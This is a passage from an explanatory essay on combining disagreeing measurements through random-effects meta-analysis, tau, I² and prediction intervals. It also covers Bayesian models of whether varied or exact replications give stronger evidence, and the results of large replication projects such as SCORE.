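tau² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

where w is 1/SE² for each study, and a negative answer counts as zero. The standard error of the average is √(10/4), or 1.58, exactly what the Birge ratio gave.

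The two methods agree here only because all the stated errors are equal. Suppose laboratory D had reported its 8 with a standard error of 0.5. Stretching the errors keeps the relative weights the same, so D has four times the weight of any other laboratory, and the estimate is 5.7 ± 1.7. The hierarchical model adds the same tau² to every laboratory's variance, which nearly evens out the weights and gives 4.1 ± 1.8. For the gravitational constant G, Merkatas and colleagues report 6.67429 ± 0.00013 from a stretching method and 6.67399 ± 0.00025 from a hierarchical one, in units of 10^−11 m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

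Which method suits medicine is in dispute. Stanley, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023), in *Unrestricted weighted least squares represent medical research better than random effects*, compared the two on 67,308 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They used standard scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. A randomly chosen review had a 79.4% chance of favouring the stretching method, which they call unrestricted weighted least squares. Hong and Reed (2025), in *Is UWLS Really Better for Medical Research?*, argued that such scores are unreliable for the small sets of studies typical of Cochrane reviews. They simulated 108,000 similar data sets in which the true effect was known. The averages from the two methods were about equally good, but the hierarchical model gave more accurate standard errors. If real studies vary as the simulated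 ones did, the simulation is the better guide to whether an interval can be trusted, because it checked the methods against a known answer.

### I² and the prediction interval

Published meta-analyses often describe disagreement with I², the share of the scatter that sampling error does not explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the four laboratories, I² is 27/30, or 90%. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a guide to its review software, gives I² as tau²/(tau² + SE²), which here is 9/10. This second formula shows that I² is relative to sampling error. If the laboratories had larger samples and standard errors of 0.5, with the same tau of 3, I² would be 97%. With standard errors of 3, it would be 50%. The true values would differ by the same amount in all of these cases, and tau measures that amount.

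Tau also gives a forecast for a laboratory that has not yet run the experiment. The 95% prediction interval for its true value is

average ± t × √(tau² + SE of the average²)

The multiplier t comes from a t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating tau from few studies. Cochrane's software uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, so for four laboratories t is 3.18 and the prediction interval runs from −6.8 to 14.8. An older convention uses k − 2, which widens the interval to between −10.6 and 18.6. With k − 1, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −1.0 to 9.0.

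If 100 laboratories produced the same average and the same tau, the confidence interval would shrink to between 3.4 and 4.6. But the prediction interval would still run from −2 to 10, because the true value would still vary just as much from one laboratory to the next.

Many reviewers have ignored this variation. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports a check of 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the studies may have varied moderately or a lot (I² above 25%), but the reviewers pooled them as if they shared one effect, without explaining why.

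### From full pooling to unrelated effects

The hierarchical model includes both of the options researchers usually start with. If tau is 0, all the laboratories have the same true value, and the model is ordinary pooling. If tau is very large, knowing one laboratory's true value doesn't help estimate another's, and each result stands alone. Between these extremes, the model moves each laboratory's estimate part of the way towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. The weight on the laboratory's own result is tau²/(tau² + SE²).

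| tau | Standard error of the average | Estimate for laboratory D | How much better a tau of 3 predicts the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 23,000 times |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6 | 36 times |
| 3 | 1.58 | 7.6 | equal |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.96 | 8 times |
| very large | without limit | 8 | without limit |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed scatter around the average if tau is 3 with its probability for the tau in that row. Whether to pool depends on tau, and the data provide evidence about its value. Here they almost rule out full pooling, and they give weaker evidence against treating the laboratories as unrelated.

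In a Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a prior for tau. Alongi and colleagues use this prior to place the studies on their scale from replication to extension, with a prior concentrated near zero at the replication end. The limit of complete independence can't be computed exactly because the data then provide no information about the overall mean, so Alongi and colleagues approximate it by fixing tau at a value that their prior gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding.

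A continuous prior on tau, the standard deviation of the true effects across laboratories, gives no probability to tau being exactly zero. Yet it is often a serious possibility that every laboratory measures the same effect. *A Primer on Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis* (Gronau, Heck and colleagues, 2021) therefore considers four hypotheses, which combine an average effect that is either zero or unknown with a tau that is either zero or unknown. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 25%. After updating these probabilities on the data, the researcher adds up those of the hypotheses relevant to the question, without first having to choose between pooling and a hierarchical model.

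Gronau and colleagues' example is a replication by 19 laboratories of the claim that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling ten books they read at school. The probability of no effect and no variation rose from 25% to 75.4%. Variation around an average effect of zero ended at 14.3%, a constant effect at 8.7% and a varying effect at 1.6%. To test for an effect, they compare the combined probability of the two hypotheses without an average effect (89.7%) with that of the two with one (10.3%), which gives odds of 8.7 to 1 against an effect. The same comparison for variation, 84.1% with 15.9%, gives 5.3 to 1 against. The odds against an effect rose to about 48 to 1 with a prior that allowed only effects in the predicted direction, and to 200 to 1 with one centred on a typical effect size in psychology. With more than two hypotheses, these ratios also depend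 on the hypotheses' starting probabilities.

For the four laboratories, averaging over models would change little. If every tau from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand, the scatter favours a varying true value over a constant one by nearly 10,000 to 1, so the pooled model gets almost no weight. Averaging is more useful when there are few studies and the scatter is mild, because neither model is clearly right. Averaging can't help if all the models are wrong, and all four of Gronau's assume that true values follow a normal distribution around a single centre.

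### What the average can hide

Suppose laboratories A and C worked at 15 degrees and found 1 and 2, while B and D worked at 25 degrees and found 5 and 8. The average of 4 doesn't describe the results at either temperature. Alongi and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which strong effects in opposite directions average to almost zero. A meta-analysis would report no effect, even though the treatment helped in some places and did harm in others.

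Defenders of the hierarchical model can reply that μ is not meant to describe any one laboratory. The average is the right figure for someone who will use the method in many places with the same mix of conditions, while the prediction interval is right for someone who will use it in only one. Both answers assume that the next place resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble one another. That may not hold, because four laboratories that happened to take an interest in a topic are seldom a random sample.

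When tau represents hidden errors instead of real differences, as it presumably does for a constant of nature such as G, the hierarchical model assumes that these errors average to zero across laboratories. Tau measures only the part of the error that differs between laboratories, so the hierarchical model and the Birge ratio both miss any error the laboratories share, just as the pollster missed the shared error in estimates of the Emperor's height.

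One cautious response is to report the scatter of the results as the uncertainty, without dividing it by the square root of the number of results. Merkatas and colleagues point out that Henry Cavendish seems to have done this when he measured the density of the Earth in 1797 and 1798. His 23 determinations with the better of two wires averaged 5.48 grams per cubic centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.19. He thought an error as large as 0.38, twice the standard deviation, very unlikely. Modern methods would give his average a standard error of 0.04. Reporting the scatter protects against shared errors only if they are no larger than the differences between runs, so it is more a precaution than a solution.

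Tau can also hide a single bad study. Suppose the four results had been 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 10. Tau is then 2.9, almost the same as for 1, 5, 2 and 8, and the average is 5.5 ± 1.5. But three of the laboratories agree closely, with an average of 4 ± 0.58. The hierarchical model attributes the spread to variation among all four laboratories, although most of it comes from one. It also treats the stray result as an ordinary draw from a normal distribution of true values. *The normality assumption on between-study random effects was questionable* (2023) examined Cochrane meta-analyses with at least ten studies and found the normality assumption questionable in a considerable number of them.

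Merkatas and colleagues respond with a more flexible model that has several groups, each with its own tau. Each measurement belongs to each group with some probability, and its extra variance is the average of the tau² values, weighted by those probabilities. Measurements near the consensus can then keep errors close to their stated ones, while distant measurements get much larger errors. For G this gives 6.67408 ± 0.00024. But even with only two groups, the model has 19 unknowns for 16 measurements, so the result must depend a good deal on the priors.

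Dropping studies because their results disagree with the others is simple, but the remaining studies will then always agree. Researchers can instead weight studies by the appraised quality of their methods, but Gelman and O'Rourke warn that this can be disastrous. They prefer to model the raw data, which makes a fault in one study easier to see.

### Two topics with the same summary

Alongi and colleagues constructed an example in which the usual summaries miss a clear difference. Two topics each have two studies of 25 observations each, and the question is whether the effect exceeds 0.1.

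| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the two studies | 1.0 and −0.11 | 0.79 and 0.39 |
| Their standard errors | 0.14 and 0.40 | 0.59 and 0.42 |
| Chance that each study's true effect exceeds 0.1 | 100% and 50% | 88% and 83% |
| Chance that the shared effect exceeds 0.1 | 81% | 80% |
| Estimate of tau | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Reporting only the average effect would make topics 1 and 2 look equivalent, and their estimates of tau differ little. But the studies in topic 2 suggest similar effects, while in topic 1 an effect above 0.1 is certain in one study and has even odds in the other. Alongi and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the probability that the individual studies' true effects agree, alongside the average effect and tau.

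They suspect that the second study in topic 1 is imprecise and possibly unreliable, and that the effects don't really differ. If so, the remedy is another study. If the effects do differ, running the same study again would be a waste, and the right conclusion is that the finding doesn't hold everywhere. But imprecision alone is a weak explanation, because the standard error of 0.40 already allows for it. The two estimates differ by 2.6 times their combined standard error, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred pairs. For their suspicion to be right, the study would need some problem beyond noisy measurements.

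Tau fails in this example because two studies give very little information about how much studies vary, so the estimates of 0.60 and 0.49 barely moved from the prior mean of 0.57. The ordinary Q statistic does distinguish the topics: it is 6.8 for topic 1 and 0.3 for topic 2, where about 1 would be typical. The example is therefore good evidence against relying on the average and tau when there are two studies, but weaker evidence that existing statistics can't detect the difference.

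### Looking for the condition that differs

Tau measures how much results disagree but doesn't explain why. If temperature explains the disagreement among the four laboratories, knowing that is more useful than knowing tau. The two laboratories at 15 degrees average 1.5 and the two at 25 degrees average 6.5, each with a standard error of 0.71. The difference between the temperatures accounts for 25 of the total Q of 30. The remaining 5 has two degrees of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The two estimates replace a single average that had a very wide margin of error, and they allow a prediction for a fifth laboratory if its room temperature is known.

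People can easily find an explanation for the disagreement when there isn't one. Suppose four laboratories get four different results. A feature that is unrelated to the results but divides the laboratories two and two has a one in three chance of separating the two lower results from the two higher ones. Someone who tries ten unrelated features of this kind has a 98% chance of finding at least one that does so. According to Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of variation reliably.

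An explanation found this way is a hypothesis to test in a new experiment. One laboratory could run the measurement at both temperatures and check for the difference of 5 that the explanation predicts. If the difference appears, the researchers have learned from the original disagreement that the quantity depends on temperature. If it doesn't, the tau of 3 remains unexplained.

Physicists measuring G have sometimes traced a discrepancy to a mistake in the experiment. A result published in 1999 was 6.6699 ± 0.0007, but the physicists had not allowed for the gravity of the air displaced by their heavy masses or for the masses' uneven density. Correcting for both in 2005 changed the value to 6.6723 ± 0.0009, a shift of more than three of the original standard errors. Widening the error bars would have made the 1999 result look compatible with the others without revealing either problem.

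Sometimes the search for a cause only narrows the possibilities. In *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026) report the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. They took the balance that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) had built and ran it at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the same geometry and several documented modifications. The BIPM had found 6.67554 ± 0.00016, among the highest of the 16 values. The replication gave 6.67366 ± 0.00020, lower by about seven combined standard errors. Because the same balance gave both results, a fixed property of the balance cannot by itself explain the high value. The cause must be something that changed between the two runs, such as the modifications, the surroundings or the way the teams made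 their corrections, or an error that only one team made.

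## Is a varied replication better evidence than an exact one?

Little had changed between the two runs of the BIPM balance, so when they disagreed, the physicists had fewer places to look for the cause. When two runs agree, however, most scientists would prefer that a lot had changed. Philosophers call the principle behind this preference the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied results support a hypothesis more strongly than the same number of similar results. The thesis works well for errors that stay fixed from run to run, but it can fail when errors are random. A varied replication that fails is also harder to interpret than an exact one that fails.

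### Why a predictable result adds little

Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, examines two Bayesian arguments for the thesis. The more common one considers a hypothesis H that implies both results, so that P(E1, E2 | H) = 1. Bayes' rule then becomes

P(H | E1, E2) = P(H) / [P(E1) × P(E2 | E1)]

After a successful experiment, almost everyone expects an exact repeat to give the same result, whether or not they believe H. P(E2 | E1) is then close to 1, so dividing by it changes the probability of H little. Suppose H starts at 20% and implies a first result that had a 50% chance of occurring. Observing that result raises H to 40%. If an exact repeat then has a 95% chance of agreeing, its agreement raises H only to 42%. If a different experiment instead has a 60% chance of giving the result that H implies, that result raises H to 67%.

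The physicist Allan Franklin and the philosopher Colin Howson made a similar argument in 1984. Franklin writes in *The Replication Problem* that they counted two experiments as different if their apparatus relied on different theories, as a mercury thermometer and an infrared one do. He thinks that repeating an experiment mainly shows that the apparatus works consistently, while getting the same result under changed conditions is evidence that the result is correct.

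Wayne objects that P(E2 | E1) depends on how surprising E2 is as well as on how similar it is to E1. In November 1974, teams at two particle accelerators independently discovered the same new particle, the J/ψ. The two results were very similar, yet they supported the leading theory of subatomic forces more strongly than a wide range of less surprising measurements did. The thesis should therefore be limited to comparisons between results that were about equally probable beforehand. Wayne also notes that judgements of similarity depend on theory. Before James Clerk Maxwell's work, physicists reasonably regarded light and electromagnetism as unrelated, and the formula does not explain why they later changed their minds.

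The other argument, proposed by the philosopher Paul Horwich in 1982, is that varied evidence is better because it eliminates more of the plausible rival hypotheses. Wayne finds this circular, at least when every hypothesis makes definite predictions, because Horwich also defines varied evidence as evidence that eliminates more rivals.

Even if Horwich's argument doesn't explain why variety is valuable, it helps in deciding what to vary. In the reaction-time experiment, someone might suspect that the software plays the sound late. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory with the same software won't test that suspicion, even if the volunteers are older and live in another country, because a real difference and a late sound predict the same result. A useful test would be in a laboratory with different software, where the two explanations predict different results.

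### When one instrument beats two

The more common argument assumes that the results are certain if H is true, which is rarely the case with real instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, dropped this assumption and found that two positive results from one instrument are sometimes stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two instruments.

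In a simple version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, and then it always reports the truth. Otherwise it ignores the truth and reads positive at random, with probability a on each run. After two positives, the likelihood ratios for H are:

One instrument used twice: 1 + r / [a² × (1 − r)]

Two instruments used once each: (1 + r / [a × (1 − r)])²

The single instrument gives stronger evidence when 1 − 2a is greater than r / (1 − r). This requires both r and a to be below one half, so the instrument must be more likely unreliable than reliable, and an unreliable one must read positive less than half the time. If r and a are both 0.1, the likelihood ratio is about 12 for one instrument and 4.5 for two. If both are 0.5, it is 5 for one instrument and 9 for two.

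For example, when r and a are both 0.1, a second positive multiplies the evidence for H by 5.7 if it comes from the same instrument and by 2.1 if it comes from a new one. If H is false, a reliable instrument never reads positive, so the first instrument must be giving random readings. It has a 10% chance of another positive, and a new instrument has a 9% chance. If H is true, the first positive raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 10% to 53%. It then has a 57% chance of another positive, compared with 19% for a new instrument.

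When r and a are 0.5, there is less to learn about the instrument. If H is true, the old instrument has an 83% chance of a second positive and a new one has a 75% chance. If H is false, the old instrument has a 50% chance and the new one has a 25% chance, because the new one may be reliable and therefore read negative. The new instrument is now the better test, with a likelihood ratio of 3 compared with 1.7 for the old one.

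Which design gives stronger evidence can also depend on the number of runs. If r and a are both 0.3, two positives give a ratio of 5.8 with one instrument used twice and 5.9 with two instruments used once each. Three positives give a ratio of 17 with one instrument used three times and 14 with three instruments used once each.

### Errors that stay the same

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replies that scientists seldom worry about instruments that produce a new random result on every run. He imagines an economist who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits raise unemployment in France. The economist calculates the correlation between benefits and unemployment across several countries, then runs the same command again. If the correlation is misleading because something else affects both benefits and unemployment, the second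 calculation will give the same misleading number. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source could give a different answer the second time, so the agreement would wrongly count as evidence that the correlation was reliable.

Claveau instead gives an unreliable source a fixed bias. With probability a it always reads positive, and otherwise it always reads negative. Once a source has given one positive, it will always give another. Repeating the test therefore adds nothing, as with Test B, and two independent sources are always better than one.

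| Likelihood ratio for H | r = 0.1, a = 0.1 | r = 0.5, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 2.1 | 3 |
| Two positives, two instruments | 4.5 | 9 |
| Two positives, one instrument that may guess at random | 12 | 5 |
| Two positives, one instrument that may have a fixed bias | 2.1 | 3 |

Which row applies depends on what is likely to be wrong. Using the same instrument again is a good way to detect errors that vary from run to run, but it can't detect errors that stay the same. Neither model covers an instrument that is wrong by a constant amount, such as a clock that is always five minutes slow, because its readings still depend on the true value.

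In 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory had apparently travelled faster than light, and said it looked forward to independent measurements. Claveau argues that if OPERA had repeated the experiment in exactly the same way and found the same speed, other physicists would not have cared, because the same fault would have explained both results. A different group, ICARUS, then measured neutrinos from the same CERN beam with its own detector and found that they did not exceed the speed of light. The official explanation for OPERA's result was a defect in its detector.

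ICARUS could show this even though the two experiments were only partly independent, because the suspected fault was in the detector, which was the part that differed. If ICARUS had also found neutrinos travelling faster than light, physicists would still have had to suspect the beam and its timing, which both experiments used.

### Partly shared errors

Claveau also modelled sources that share some of their possible faults. He found that more independence usually means stronger evidence, with exceptions only when each source has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Suppose r is 0.05 and a is 0.9, so that nearly every source reads positive whether or not H is true. One positive favours H by 1.06 to 1. By Claveau's formula, adding a second positive from a source that is a fifth of the way to full independence lowers this to 1.05 to 1, because the agreement makes it more likely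 that both sources are biased.

These exceptions are small, and they depend on how Claveau measures partial independence. Suppose instead that two sources share a single state with some fixed probability and are otherwise fully independent, much as in Salinas and Stanford's simulated diagnostic tests. As the probability of sharing falls, the likelihood ratio rises steadily from its value under complete sharing to its value under full independence, so the thesis has no exceptions of this kind in this model.

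Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider sources whose bias is a tendency instead of a certainty, such as drug trials that a manufacturer may have influenced. They show that the choice between using the same source again and using a new one depends only on whether a positive result from a biased trial is stronger evidence than one from an unbiased trial, and not on how probable the bias is.

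Suppose an unbiased trial detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased trial always approves a working drug, using the same source twice is better only if the biased trial approves fewer than 6.25% of useless drugs. Such a trial would be a better test than the unbiased one, so we would hardly call it biased. If a biased trial approves 30% of useless drugs and each source has an even chance of being biased, two positives from one source give a likelihood ratio of about 18, and two from different sources give about 26. For the biases people usually worry about, positives from different sources are therefore better evidence.

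### Varying the prediction instead of the instrument

A researcher can also use the same instrument to test a different consequence of the hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this can provide weaker evidence than testing the same consequence again, even if the instrument is probably reliable.

One of their cases is easier to follow as a medical example. Suppose a disease produces antibody A in 33% of patients and antibody B in 33%, and each antibody is also found in 1% of healthy people. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it isn't, it has a fixed bias, with a one-in-three chance that the bias is towards positive results. A patient begins with a 50% chance of having the disease. If the laboratory reports antibody A, the chance rises to 79%. A second report of antibody A from the same laboratory leaves it at 79%. But if the laboratory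 then reports antibody B, the chance falls to 67%.

Only about 11% of patients have both antibodies, so a laboratory that reports both may well report everything as positive. The second report therefore counts against the disease. The probability of this bias rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the report of antibody A and 67% after the report of antibody B.

Using a different laboratory for the second antibody reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two reports from independent sources raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 85% if they concern the same consequence and to 79% if they concern different ones. Such reversals can occur only when the consequence is less likely to be present if the hypothesis is true than to be absent if it is false. Many medical tests meet this condition. Claveau and Grenier call the thesis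 an "exception-prone rule of thumb", but their results give stronger support for varying the source than for varying the prediction. Fully independent sources were always better than fully shared ones in their comparisons.

### What replication is for

Much of the disagreement about exact and varied replication comes from different views of what replication is for. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, treats it as a way to check whether a finding was due to chance. If a published claim is a false positive, the same test will probably not support it again with new data. His textbook chapter *Replication Studies* says that exact replications are primarily for finding false positives and false negatives. *The Value of Direct Replication* (2014) goes further and argues that only exact replication by several laboratories can verify that an effect is reliable.

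Lakens accepts that no experiment can be repeated in every detail, but does not think this makes replication pointless. A claim usually has an unstated condition that other things are equal. The original researchers assume, for instance, that the weather or the choice of laboratory is irrelevant. A replication in which such details differ also tests that assumption.

Machery argues in *What Is a Replication?* that the only purpose of replication is to assess an experiment's reliability, and that a run that changes what the original held fixed is an extension. He concludes that the dispute over whether exact or varied replications are more valuable should disappear. If the ten laboratories treat their volunteers as a random sample and their software as fixed, testing new volunteers is replication and testing new software is extension.

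Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, replies that the distinction between exact and varied replication is meaningful and that Machery's proposal is only a misleading change of vocabulary. Fletcher and colleagues add that Machery overlooks a deeper dispute about values and how to distribute scientific resources. They are right that a new name does not settle this dispute, because a laboratory that can run only one more experiment must still decide whether to test new volunteers or new software.

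In *Replication Part I*, Laymon and Franklin (2021) hold that the main purpose of replication is to find confounding causes, which are factors other than the one under study that may have produced the result. They see little value in an exact repeat because it may reproduce the original experiment's faults. At best, it may reveal a cause that happened to vary between the runs. They quote the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark that serious repetitions of experiments are usually attempts "to do the same thing better".

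Their example of success is the Higgs boson, which two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, discovered at almost the same time with different detectors. Each team saw the particle in two kinds of decay. CMS measured its mass as 125.3 gigaelectronvolts and ATLAS as 126.0, a difference of about one combined standard error. The teams shared a collider, but two groups at Fermilab in the United States found a weaker signal at the same mass.

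Lakens's view differs from Laymon and Franklin's partly because their fields have different standards. Psychologists commonly accept a result about two standard errors from zero, which chance alone produces about once in 20 attempts. Particle physicists claim a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from zero, which happens by chance less than once in a million attempts. A physicist with a result that strong has little reason to check for a chance finding, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about systematic error, whereas a psychologist with a result at two standard errors has reason to worry about both.

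Using different apparatus does not guarantee independent errors, because the experimenters can share an expectation. Laymon and Franklin describe measurements of η+−, a measure of a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. The early measurements agreed with one another and averaged (1.95 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³. The measurements after 1973 also agreed with one another but averaged (2.27 ± 0.02) × 10⁻³, more than eight standard errors higher. Nobody has found the cause, but later work supports the higher value.

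One possible explanation is a bandwagon effect, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence described. Experimenters whose result is far from the accepted value keep looking for mistakes, and they stop when the result gets close to it. Several teams can then agree because they all stopped near the same value. Blind analysis, in which a team fixes its rules for selecting data before it sees the result, protects against this, and both Higgs teams used it.

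### Doubts about both kinds of replication

Devezer and Buzbas, in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, doubt that either kind of replication can show whether a scientific claim is true. They define an exact replication as one that uses an equivalent statistical model, equivalent procedures and a sample of the same size from the same population. Even in an exact replication, how often a result recurs depends on the design of the experiment as well as on the truth. In their earlier simulation, scientists often made true discoveries that they could not reproduce, and in other cases they reproduced every result without ever finding the true model.

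Another problem with a varied replication is that its result may reflect the phenomenon itself, a flaw in the original experiment, a flaw in the replication, or a difference between the two experiments. Devezer and Buzbas believe that most published experiments are not ready for replication, and that researchers should first develop a more precise theory or systematically explore which conditions matter.

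This is a good argument against treating one success or failure as conclusive, but a weaker argument that a replication provides no evidence. Devezer and Buzbas point out that even an exact replication cannot eliminate sampling error, but it can still make chance a much poorer explanation. In Lakens's example of combining significant and non-significant results, each significant result multiplied the odds of a real effect by 16. Devezer and Buzbas also accept that a planned series of varied experiments can help show which conditions matter, which is different from using a single varied experiment in place of an exact one.

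### When a varied replication fails

Suppose a published effect has three possible explanations. There is a 50% chance that the effect is real, a 30% chance that the result was a fluke and a 20% chance that a fixed fault in the apparatus produced it. A replication has an 80% chance of success if the effect is real or if the fault is present, and a 5% chance otherwise. An exact replication keeps the fault. A varied replication removes it, but there is a 30% chance that the changes also remove a real effect, perhaps because the new materials are unsuitable. The probabilities after each outcome are:

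| | Real effect | Chance | Fault in the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any replication | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Exact replication succeeds | 70% | 3% | 28% |
| Exact replication fails | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| Varied replication succeeds | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Varied replication fails | 31% | 41% | 28% |

A successful varied replication is the best evidence for the effect, because it counts against both chance and a fault as explanations. A successful exact replication nearly rules out chance but makes a fault more likely than before. If an exact replication fails, chance becomes the leading explanation by a wide margin, but if a varied one fails, a real effect, chance and a fault all remain plausible.

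A failed varied replication is weaker evidence against an effect when the changes were more likely to remove it. If there were a 60% chance that the changes would remove a real effect, a failure would lower the probability of the effect only from 50% to 41%, while a success would still raise it to 88%. Researchers who count every successful varied replication in favour of a theory but blame the changed conditions for every failure therefore overstate the support for the theory, because the failures still count somewhat against it.

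What a failed replication shows also depends on how broad the original claim was. A failure among pensioners counts against the claim that people in general react faster to sounds than to lights, even if the effect is real among students. The same failure is irrelevant if the claim was only about students. Lakens's point about unstated conditions applies here, since many claims don't specify where they are supposed to hold.

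When a varied replication gives a different result, it is often hard to tell which change was responsible. In *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, Spescha (2026) writes that social scientists comparing conflicting studies usually pick some plausible difference, such as the country, as the explanation, although many other things differed too. He thinks laboratory scientists have an advantage because they can often test the parts of an apparatus separately.

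Blaming the changed conditions is a legitimate defence if it leads to a testable prediction. The dispute about the ether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled, is an example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing two light beams travelling at right angles. They expected the beams' pattern to shift by 0.4 of a fringe when they rotated the apparatus, but found less than a twentieth of that.

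Laymon and Franklin (2021) recount in *Replication Part II* that the physicist Dayton Miller repeated the experiment for years and kept finding a small shift. Other physicists used smaller instruments with better insulation, and their results came closer to zero as the instruments improved. Miller replied that the insulation had kept out the ether. The others had changed a condition that might have mattered, which is the usual problem with a failed varied replication.

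If the shifts came from the Earth's motion through the ether, as Miller claimed, measurements at different times of year should all fit a single motion of the Earth through space. His measurements from April, August and September 1925 and February 1926 did not. Laymon and Franklin conclude that this could have been enough to reject his explanation without appealing to Einstein's theory of relativity, which also predicts no shift. The most likely cause of his results was temperature. The physicist Georg Joos calculated that a difference of 1/500 of a degree between the arms of the instrument would produce a shift of the size Miller saw, and that the body heat of an observer standing nearby could be enough to create that difference.

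## What have large replication projects found?

Since 2014, teams of researchers have replicated published findings in bulk, mostly in psychology and the social sciences. About half of the findings have again produced a significant result, and the new effects have averaged about half the size of the originals. Researchers disagree about what this rate means, partly because most projects replicate each finding only once and so cannot measure how much its effect varies between laboratories.

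### SCORE: one new run for each claim

The newest large project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. All the claims were positive results, and the team tested only one claim from most papers. Some replicators collected new data, while others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed.

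The team randomly sampled 1,500 papers, but money, time and the availability of suitable researchers determined which ones it could replicate. It started work on 198 and finished 164. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. The median sample size was 545, compared with 206 in the originals. If the original estimates had been accurate, the typical replication would have had a 99.6% chance of a significant result.

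The replications found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. The rate is 49.3% when each paper has equal weight, however many claims it contains. Which figure is better depends on whether claims from the same paper are independent, because if they succeed or fail together, each paper is effectively one observation.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences this large between the six fields would often occur by chance (p = 0.76).

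These results resemble those of earlier projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported replicating 36% of 100 results in psychology. Across several later projects in the social sciences, about half of the replications with large enough samples succeeded.

Selective reporting is one likely reason effects shrink. When Tyner and colleagues extracted every claim from 200 papers, significant or not, they estimated that 89.6% were significant. Some shrinkage would occur even if journals published everything, because the team replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to give a positive result when chance has inflated its estimate.

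Another 24 claims (8.8%) gave a significant result in the opposite direction. This happens 2.5% of the time if there is no effect, and less often if the effect is real and in the original direction, so chance alone could explain only about seven of the 24. In most of the others, the true effect in the new data probably ran the other way, either because the original researchers had the direction wrong or because the effect differs between settings.

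### Thirteen ways to count a success

Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other measures of success. The success rate by paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure, with a median of 49.3%. A made-up example shows why the measures differ so much. Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication tests 545 people. Both sample sizes are the medians in SCORE. The columns below show how three measures classify four possible replication results.

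| Correlation in the replication | Significant in the same direction | Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | Both studies pooled are significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no | no | yes |
| 0.16 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.25 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.34 | yes | no | yes |

Pooling gave the highest success rate in SCORE. It counts even a correlation of 0.01 as a success, because the total includes the original study, which was already significant by a wide margin. Tyner and colleagues caution against relying on combined measures where selective reporting or publication may have inflated the original results, as is likely here. The interval measure gave the lowest rate. It treats a replication with a larger effect than the original as a failure, so it is better suited to checking the exact size of an effect than to testing whether one exists.

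### What a single replication can reveal

Whether a replication's result is significant depends on the sample size as well as on the true effect. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people has about a 65% chance of a significant result, and one with 2,000 people has a more than 99% chance. So a failed replication of the typical SCORE size is strong evidence against a correlation as large as 0.25 but only weak evidence against one of 0.10.

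Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, calculated the chance that a significant result will be significant again in a replication as large as the original. In experimental economics, the chance is about 25% for a result with a p-value of 0.05 and 40% for one with a p-value of 0.01. It reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00006, as it was for 16.7% of the findings in their sample. The chances are lower in psychology and experimental social science.

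They also estimated how much one replication should change a reader's mind. After an original result with a p-value of 0.05, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, and a failed one raises it only to 21%. In terms of likelihood ratios, a success is about 9 times as likely if the effect is not close to zero, and a failure is about 1.4 times as likely if it is. Failures are weak evidence because studies of this size often miss real effects.

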